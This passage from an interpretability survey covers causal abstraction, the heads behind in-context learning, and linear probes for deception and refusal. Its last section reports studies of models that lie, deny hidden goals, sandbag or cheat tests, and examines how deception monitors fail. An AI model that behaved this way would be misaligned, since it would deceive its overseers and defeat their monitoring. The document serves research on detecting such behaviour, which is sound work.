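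The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. For the task of naming the recipient, they tested an algorithm whose intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the swaps gave the intended answer 100 per cent of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Another task was to decide whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched. When the maps were rotations, the relevant variables had seemed easy to find in a small network's early layers and much harder to find in its third. That difference disappeared with flexible maps.

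Flexible maps therefore have the same weakness as flexible probes, and some of the same remedies apply. One is the random-network control from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which a map fails if a random network can match its score. Another is testing on new data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the learned maps on names that had not appeared in training, the maps failed, as a lookup table would. But the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary train-test split wouldn't have revealed the problem.

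Another response is to allow only linear maps. In a model with 410 million parameters, Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps became more successful during training, roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most flexible map succeeded from the start. They find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do store information nonlinearly. If that remains true, researchers lose little by requiring φ to be linear, but whether a network implements an algorithm would still depend partly on which maps they agree to allow.

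Linear maps are not safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in the normal way. They add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and has no outgoing connections. Suppose that the model's own number signal is −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones. A researcher patches from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" along the direction halfway between the two:

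(gender, number) = (−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The model now continues with "are". This result would wrongly suggest that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural. As in the three-unit network, an unused signal changes a second signal that affects the output. But here the model regularly uses the second signal, and +0.5 is that signal's normal value for a plural subject. A search for unusual activity in later layers might therefore miss the problem.

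The 2026 paper reports that DAS finds such *parasite features* in real models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The gender example also suggests a control. Before concluding that a network implements a plausible algorithm, a researcher can run the same search for an implausible one, with the same kind of map and amount of data. If the search also succeeds for an algorithm in which gender determines the verb's number, its success with the plausible algorithm is weak evidence that the network implements it. Hewitt and Liang's random labels are a similar control for probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that a 2024 paper by Arora and colleagues had already adapted them for interventions.

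## Which attention heads drive in-context learning: one dispute worked through

A capable language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it answers "dirty" without being told the task or having its weights changed. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, or *few-shot* learning when the prompt contains a few worked examples. One line of research traced this ability to heads with a particular attention pattern, while another used patching and found mostly different heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models and explained much, but not all, of the disagreement.

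### Heads that continue a repeated pattern

Elhage and colleagues had discovered *induction heads* in very small models. If a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" later appears again, an induction head at the second "Mrs" attends to the earlier "Dursley" and raises the logit of "Dursley". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined these heads by two properties, which they tested on a sequence of random tokens repeated once. *Prefix matching* means the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *Copying* means the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

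They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, because the same heads can also match items that are merely similar. To measure in-context learning, they used the model's loss, which is the negative log-probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Late tokens are easier to predict than early ones because the model has more context to use, so they compared two positions:

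token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The name comes from Yin and Steinhardt, who also reversed the original sign so that a higher value is better.

In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. Standard one-layer models showed no such jump. They can't form induction heads, which need a head in an earlier layer to copy information from each token to the next. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could use the preceding token directly, one-layer models improved too. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the in-context learning, and the QK and OV circuits explained how the heads worked.

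The evidence from weights, activations and interventions was therefore consistent, but only for small models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models and described their evidence there as correlational. They warned that some other mechanism might form at the same time as induction heads. They also noted that "in-context learning" can mean either few-shot learning or falling loss, and that they measured falling loss.

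### Heads that carry the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from interventions. They ran a model on many prompts that demonstrate one task and averaged each head's output at the last token, giving ā. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt p̃ no longer demonstrated the task. They replaced one head's output a with ā and measured how much the probability of the right answer y rose:

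function-vector score = P(y | p̃, a := ā) − P(y | p̃)

They averaged this score over prompts and tasks. The highest-scoring heads are *function-vector heads*, and the sum of their average outputs on a task is its *function vector*. They used ten heads in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. On questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples, adding the function vector to prompts with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent.

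These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. That resembles induction, since each answer follows a colon and the prompt ends with a colon. But Todd and colleagues found that some of the heads did not show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens. Someone who searched for important heads by that pattern would have missed those heads.

### Separating two correlated kinds of head

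Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores for every head in models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For the induction score, they gave each model 50 random tokens r₁ … r₅₀ and then the same tokens again, r′₁ … r′₅₀. With A for the attention that a head at one token pays to another,

induction score = Σ_i A(r′_i → r_{i+1}) / total attention

They averaged it over 1,000 random sequences and compared the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models the two groups shared no heads, and in the other five they overlapped by 5–15 per cent. Yet the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

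This correlation can distort an ablation even when the two top groups don't overlap. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so each top group contains 20. If all 20 function-vector heads lie between the 90th and 95th percentiles for induction, removing the top 10 per cent of heads by induction score also removes all of them.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore used *ablation with exclusion*. When they removed the heads with the highest induction scores, they skipped any head in the top 2 per cent by function-vector score and took the next one instead. They did the reverse when removing function-vector heads. They mean-ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of a model's heads and tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to compute the function-vector scores.

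Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models above one billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially.

The comparison favours function-vector heads because their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers. The induction score measures only attention on random text and leaves out copying, which was half of the original definition of an induction head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a score for prefix matching alone was worse than a score for the whole head at identifying the training examples that promote induction. A head that matches similar items but never identical ones could also get a low induction score.

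Exclusion also has a drawback. If a head does both jobs, it stays in the model when the experimenter removes induction heads, so the experiment doesn't measure what it contributes through induction. The result shows that few-shot learning in these models doesn't depend much on heads that score highly *only* for induction, but it is weaker evidence that induction itself contributes nothing.

### Two outcomes with one name

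Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons for the conflict with earlier work and think the choice of outcome measure is the most important. When they repeated the ablations with exclusion but measured the token-loss difference, the ranking reversed in models above 345 million parameters.

| Heads removed, with exclusion | Few-shot accuracy, models above 1 billion parameters | Token-loss difference, models above 345 million |
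|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Falls about as little as with random heads | Falls more |
| Function-vector heads | Falls sharply | Falls less |

So induction heads can matter most for one outcome and function-vector heads for the other. Because both sides used ablation, a rule giving interventions priority over observations would not have settled the dispute.

The formula helps explain the reversal. If removing one group of heads raises the loss by 0.2 at both token 50 and token 500, the model gets worse, but the difference in loss between the two positions stays the same. If removing another group raises the loss by 0.05 at token 50 and 0.2 at token 500, the difference falls by 0.15.

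Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found roughly this pattern when they removed 9 per cent of the heads from models with about three billion parameters. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more harm early in the text than removing induction heads, but this harm then largely levelled off. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position.

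A training experiment also links the token-loss difference to copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model, Hapax, without rewarding it for predictable repetition. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token out of the training loss, which excluded 31.7 per cent of all tokens. Hapax became much worse at repeating random sequences, and its token-loss difference deteriorated during training instead of jumping. At positions where copying could not supply the answer, Hapax's token-loss difference was at least as good as a normally trained model's.

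The other two reasons are the correlation between head types, which earlier ablations had not controlled for, and model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. The difference between the two effects grew with model size, so the small models in which Olsson and colleagues could test induction heads most thoroughly were a poor guide to large ones.

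### Blocking the induction pattern

One earlier result is harder to explain this way. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy directly in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they didn't. In another, it sorted pairs of words, such as a fruit and an animal, into four arbitrary classes.

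They removed the 1 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and compared the damage with the damage from removing random heads in the same layers. In a separate test, they kept the selected heads but blocked their induction pattern, so a head at a colon, for example, could not attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with 10 examples for the letter task and 20 for the word task.

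| Model and task | Intact | Selected heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 76.5 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 77.3 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 76.8 |

In Llama, 1 per cent of the heads is only about ten. Removing 3 per cent of the heads lowered accuracy on repeated letters to 51.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

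Neither the outcome measure nor small models can explain these effects. The correlation between induction and function-vector scores might explain them, because Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt did not test these two models, but in the models they did test, the top induction heads and top function-vector heads overlapped little or not at all. For the correlation to explain the whole drop in Llama, a few shared heads among the ten would have to cause most of it.

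Blocking the attention pattern shows that the selected heads matter because of where they attend, but it doesn't show whether they then copy a label or pass on a description of the task. Function-vector heads also read the answers in the examples, so blocking access to those answers would disable them too.

The choice of task probably explains part of the remaining conflict. When the possible answers are "Foo" and "Bar" and both appear in the prompt, a model can answer by copying. It can't copy the capital of Egypt from a prompt that lists only the capitals of Greece and China. Şahin and colleagues tested both kinds of task. Where the answer was in the prompt, Hapax did worse than the normally trained model on all but one of the tasks where the difference was significant. On 34 tasks where the answer was not in the prompt, its average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 per cent for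 the normal model.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, offer another explanation. They distinguish heads that help a model recognise the possible labels from heads that help it pick the right one. In Llama3-8B, the top 10 per cent of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20 per cent for recognising the labels, but only around the top 50 per cent for picking the right one. Induction heads might therefore matter mainly because they make "Foo" and "Bar" likely answers.

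But this can't fully explain the drop in Llama. Crosbie and Shutova took the most probable permitted label as the model's answer, so a model that had lost only its preference for the permitted labels over other words would still have ranked the right label first. Since accuracy fell so far, removing the heads must also have affected the choice between labels. Repeating the experiment on the same models and tasks with exclusion would show how much of that effect comes from function-vector heads.

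### Heads that change type during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

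One suggestion is that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Another is that some heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided among more purposes. Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, which counts against the first. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores seriously impairs in-context learning, which is hard to explain if function vectors depend on a mixture of the two mechanisms.

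Hapax is a test of the first idea because its training suppressed induction from the start. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent, compared with 12 in the normal model. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that happened to share the right answer, so that copying could not help, Hapax scored 22.1 per cent on the 34 tasks, compared with 15.1 per cent for the normal model. A burst of strong induction heads is therefore unnecessary for this kind of few-shot learning. But weak prefix matching survived in Hapax, so induction could still play some part in how function-vector heads develop.

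Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse by adding short repeated sequences to the training text of models with up to one billion parameters. The models showed more induction activity but were not consistently better at few-shot tasks. Removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer still did more harm than removing random heads, especially in models trained only on natural text. The removed heads could include function-vector heads, so this finding doesn't contradict the result from the 12 models.

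### Replications and complications in 2026

Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusion on three models they had trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard transformer. Another began with four layers and grew to 36 by duplicating layers during training, and the third ran one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

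But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did, even for few-shot tasks. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. So few-shot learning depends on induction heads to a degree that varies with both a model's size and how it acquires its layers.

Group ablations can also mix helpful and harmful heads, as Xu's did. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied Pythia models that had to infer a rule for labelling pairs of numbers. Wang divided candidate function-vector heads into those that support the correct label and those that suppress it. In one test on the 410-million-parameter model, removing the supporting heads lowered the correct label's lead in log-probability by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together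 barely changed it.

The same could be true of the induction heads that seemed no more important than random heads. In the normally trained model that Şahin and colleagues used for comparison, two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores suppressed the token they should have copied.

Function-vector heads also depend on other heads to turn their output into an answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports an experiment on Gemma 2-2B using sequences with the pattern ABA. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent, but removing nine later heads reduced it to 13 per cent.

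### Choosing what to observe

A head with a high function-vector score doesn't necessarily represent the task in a general form. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used patching to find heads that affect the answer, and compared activations to find heads that respond similarly to the same relation, such as "opposite of", in different languages and question formats. The top five heads from each method did not overlap in any of the four models.

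Vectors from the heads chosen by patching steered the model more strongly when the format stayed the same, but they mixed the task with its format. A vector for opposites taken from French prompts pushed the model towards French words, and one taken from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards an opening bracket. Vectors from the heads that Opiełka and colleagues chose by observation had smaller effects, but these carried over better to new formats. The patching result is therefore more useful for identifying which heads produce the model's current answers, and the observational result is more useful for finding a representation of the task that stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

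Observation can also find function-vector heads if it measures something relevant to them. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicted a head's output from its average attention between types of token, then measured how far the actual output departed from the prediction. Heads with large departures on few-shot prompts yielded function vectors that worked about as well as those from heads chosen by patching. The measure requires one pass through the model and no interventions. Attention on repeated random tokens did poorly at finding the heads behind few-shot learning because it detects the preconditions for copying, and many few-shot tasks can't be solved by copying.

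## Probes for deception and refusal: detecting, steering and removing

Safety researchers often train probes on behaviours such as lying or refusing a dangerous request. A linear probe gives them a direction in activation space, which they can use to detect, steer or remove the behaviour. A direction that works for one of these purposes may fail for the others.

### Three uses of one direction

Let h be an activation and v the direction, scaled to length one.

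detecting: flag the response if h·v ≥ T

steering: h′ = h + αv

removing: h′ = h − (h·v)v

Detection succeeds if scores above the threshold T mostly belong to the behaviour, which shows that the behaviour is decodable. Steering succeeds if the behaviour becomes more or less common as α changes, which shows that a push along v is enough to alter it. Removal succeeds if the behaviour becomes rarer once activations have no component along v. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats steering as a test of sufficiency and removal as complementary evidence of necessity. It also extends both to k directions at once, since one may not be enough to control a behaviour. If the rows of a matrix V are the directions, and P projects onto the space they span, then

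steering: h′ = h + Vᵀα

removing: h′ = (I − P)h

Sometimes one direction passes both causal tests, steering and removal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found a direction that could produce a response mode called "derailing". Removing this direction at all 80 layers of the model reduced derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The removal covered every layer because later layers can restore a component that is removed only once.

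### Why removal can fail

A direction that works for detecting and steering a behaviour may still be a poor one to remove. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (c, r), where c reflects how formal the prompt is and r makes the model refuse whenever it is above 0.5. In the researcher's data, harmless prompts average (−6, 0) and harmful ones average (−3, 1). The harmful prompts have a higher c because they happen to be more formal. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (3, 1), which is mostly formality.

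| Intervention | Harmless prompt | Harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−6, 0), complies | (−3, 1), refuses |
| Add (3, 1) | (−3, 1), refuses | (0, 2), refuses |
| Subtract (3, 1) | (−9, −1), complies | (−6, 0), complies |
| Remove the component along (3, 1) | (−0.6, 1.8), refuses | (−0.6, 1.8), refuses |

The direction detects harmful prompts, which score higher along it, and it steers refusal both ways. But removing it makes the model refuse everything. Removal sets the component along (3, 1) to zero, a value that none of these prompts produces naturally. Because the direction combines formality and refusal, cancelling a large negative formality value also raises r. Removing (0, 1) instead would have left the harmful prompt at (−3, 0) and stopped the refusal.

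The difference between the two averages is confounded here because it includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples, so removing it may mostly delete something irrelevant. One remedy is to measure how activations vary among prompts of the same kind. If harmful prompts differ from each other mainly in formality, the researcher can delete that direction first and then subtract the averages again, which in this example gives (0, 1). The cosine between the old and new directions is 0.32, a sign that the old one contained a large confound. However, a cut-off for this cosine that suits a few models may not suit others. The remedy also fails if the refusal signal is itself the main variation among prompts of the same kind, because the first step then deletes the signal.

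Removal can also fail because the model stores the information in more than one place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates this with an activation that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first coordinate, removing its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The model's behaviour will collapse if later layers read the first coordinate and stay the same if they read the second, but the activation still contains y in both cases.

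Jiang tested this on small networks that had to track a running state, such as how deeply brackets are nested. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained another probe on the same layer. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Removing the direction reduced one bracket model's accuracy on the task by nearly a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

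Jiang then used amnesic probing, which repeats the removal until no linear probe can beat chance. This lowered the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 3 per cent. In one of the pretrained models, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by 0.02 per cent.

Jiang concludes that the size of the drop after removing one direction doesn't show whether the model needs the information. That is right, but a drop that is large compared with a random control still shows that the model was using that direction. This may be all that a developer who wants to control the model needs to know.

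Deception, which Jiang did not study, also seems to be readable in many places. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used repeated removal on models that argued for right or wrong answers. They found about 20 directions that encode deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Deleting one direction would therefore leave many others for another probe to read, and perhaps for the model to use.

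### The features a probe reads and the features a model uses

*Decodability is Not Causality* examined which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. It gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed the model to judge them incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe was a published truth direction, w, which separated true from false statements in layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98.

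The paper used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and ranked the features in two ways:

probe weight: |w·d_i|

model sensitivity: average of |∂M/∂f_i|, where M = logit("True") − logit("False")

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its activation. The first score measures how closely the feature's direction matches the probe's, and the second measures how much a small change in the feature would alter the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but it means the probe and the model mostly depend on different features.

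Ablating 54 shared features flipped 27 per cent of the answers, the largest effect among the main results. Smaller sets had less effect. The table gives averages over five runs, with 16 features in every set.

| What was ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features chosen by probe weight and typical activation | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
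| Features with the highest probe weight | 6.1% |
| Features with the highest model sensitivity | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

Features that ranked high only for the probe also flipped about 6 per cent of the answers. The first row shows that the truth probe's direction as a whole does affect behaviour, but the features with the largest weights are not necessarily responsible for that effect. A feature can match the probe's direction closely and still contribute little because it is rarely active. Taking activity into account nearly tripled the number of flips, without using any information about the model's sensitivity.

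The flips did not make the model more honest. In a run with 800 statements, accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, with 86 answers changing from "True" to "False" and only 4 changing the other way. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements. Even so, 12 per cent of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4 per cent of the "False" ones. The ablation seems to have removed support for the answer "True", whether or not that answer was correct.

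The method works only if the autoencoder captures the signal the probe uses. For a second probe, which detects code that cheats its tests, the features preserved just 26 per cent of the signal that separates cheating code from other code. Ablating those features barely changed the probe's reading of the original activations, so a null result would be weak evidence about the probe.

### Recognising a falsehood without acting on it

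A direction that detects something the model recognises may not control how the model responds to it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about places that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe distinguished invented names from real ones without error, but the model still made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things. The difference between the average activations for invented and real names also separated the two perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse *less* often.

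They found a different direction for refusal by comparing the output weights of words that begin a refusal with those of words that begin an answer. Its cosine with a detection direction built the same way was only 0.12. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction made the model decline to answer 73 per cent of questions with obviously invented names and 60 per cent of those with plausible ones.

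For comparison, they looked at whether the model wraps its answers in code formatting. A single direction both detected the formatting and, when they added it, eliminated the formatting in every answer. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between two directions couldn't predict whether a behaviour would be like formatting or like fabrication. When they built the two directions independently, the cosine was close to chance for both kinds of behaviour.

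*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) reports a similar gap in Minerva-7B, a model trained on about equal amounts of Italian and English. When a question assumed a falsehood but asked about something else, the model accepted the falsehood for 18 of 25 facts. Removing the direction of a truth probe with 77 per cent accuracy restored none of the correct answers, while removing the direction that promotes the false word restored 11 of 25. This is good evidence that the second direction matters, but the comparison is biased against the probe, because there is little reason to expect that removing a truth signal would make a model more truthful. The two removals were also at different depths.

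Detection and steering can work best at different points in the text. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B situations with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Probes on the response were right 93 per cent of the time, with honest and deceptive cases weighted equally, while probes on the last token of the prompt were right 53 per cent of the time. But steering worked best with directions found at the last prompt token. Subtracting one of these directions lowered the average rating for deceptive omissions from 50 to 14 on a scale from 0 to 100, and adding it raised the rating to 88.

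One possible explanation is that individual activations overlap too much for any probe to tell them apart, while their averages still differ in a useful direction because averaging many examples cancels most of the noise. Steering also doesn't single out one direction. At the last prompt token, directions from spontaneous and instructed deception were nearly unrelated (cosines of at most 0.05 at the layer where Luikham's probes worked best), but directions from both settings could steer the model.

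### The thermometer argument

A company could use a deception probe to choose which responses to check, even if removing the probe's direction from the model left it just as deceptive.

Cooney, Africa and Irving defend a version of this view in *Did you lie?* (2026), calling it the *weak hope* for lie detectors. Because the aim is to prevent harm, a detector that responds to something correlated with lying, such as misbehaviour in general, can still help auditors as one tool among several. They contrast this with the *strong hope*, that detectors could support claims such as "with at least 95 per cent probability, this model does not believe it has goal G". Ying and colleagues likewise suggest that their domain-general truth directions, which worked poorly for steering, may be useful only for monitoring.

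The argument supports monitoring in general but doesn't show that any particular probe is good. We trust thermometers because mercury expands with heat the same way for every patient, and because manufacturers check the scale against known temperatures. A deception probe would have to respond to lies unlike those in its training data, and its threshold would have to stay accurate when the company updates the model.

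### New kinds of lying

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model is told to act as either an honest or a deceptive person, then given the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. Because the statement is unfinished, the probe has to rely on the model's apparent intention and not on whether the statement is true. Trained on these simple examples, it also detected a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately underperforming on tests, with AUROCs above 0.96.

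Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses from Gemma 2 9B. One set came from a game in which, according to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the model has to convince the user of something it believes to be false, such as that it is human. The probe's AUROC was 0.984 on that set, but 0.374 on a set where the model misstated known facts under pressure. Guessing would give 0.5, so on the second set the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive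 than lies.

The wording of the instructions accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in performance between probes, and the choice of factual statements for less than 3 per cent. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The original probe averaged 0.689 over the ten test sets, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set would have given an average of 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the test results. Probes trained and tested on examples from the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the model's activations contained a signal for nearly every kind of deception. The original probe had learned a signal that was missing or reversed for some kinds of deception.

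Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance (about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Adding sycophantic lies to the training data solved this. The researchers could explain almost all the variation in how well probes transferred with a weighted cosine between probe directions:

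similarity(A, B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so directions in which the activations hardly vary have little effect on the measure. This measure explained 98 per cent of the variation, against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. But computing it requires w_B, a probe trained on the new kind of lie, so a company can't use it for a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of.

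Cooney and colleagues tested models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning. Researchers train such *model organisms* to misbehave in a known way, so they can check whether a detector is right. One model assumed that every user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed it knew the truth. They compared the original method with a new probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?". The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers.

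| Probe and measure | Prompted lies | Lies learned in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Original method, AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question, balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Follow-up question, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

They trained new probes for every fine-tuned model, so outdated probes can't explain the drop. They also gave ordinary models a written instruction to keep the secret about gender. The original method was near chance on these models, so it seems to fail on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on them, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. On the trained lies, the original method kept an AUROC of 0.75 while its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance. The lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

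More varied training data can help a great deal. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations of 28 types. About half contain a falsehood that a reader can identify from the text or common knowledge. They then tested the probes on lies that the text alone can't expose. For instance, two models may deny a hidden goal in the same words when only one has it. The tests included denials by eight model organisms, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately does badly at maths.

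Their probes also did well at monitoring agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. On one benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions, and the probe took much less compute to run. This strongly supports the thermometer argument, since the result doesn't depend on removing or steering anything. The result on hidden goals is less clearly a success for probing. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for one of the best probes.

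One of the failures involved a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. Their probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials to business customers, with 2 per cent false alarms. When free users asked the same question, it flagged 2 per cent of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona does not believe it has the goal. If so, those denials were not lies and the probe's result was correct, but someone who questioned the model only as a free user would have missed the goal.

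### After an update

The probes in the last two studies were trained on the model they monitored, but a company might update its model and keep the old probe, which could then become less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties, including harmful requests and refusal, on two models, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 per cent of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent.

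New probes recovered most of the loss, so fine-tuning had usually moved the signal rather than erased it. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by learning a map from the updated model's activations back to the original's. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but by a lenient standard. A probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

A probe can also fail without any drop in AUROC. Suppose its scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 gives 1 per cent false alarms. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the ranking of prompts stays the same and so does AUROC, but 15 per cent of harmless prompts now cross the threshold.

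Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found changes this large in practice. They set probes that detect harmful prompts to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, then compared the rates before and after public updates to language models. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the rate to its target in all nine comparisons from the first half of the study. Mapping the activations back, as Duan did, preserved AUROC but often left the old threshold wrong.

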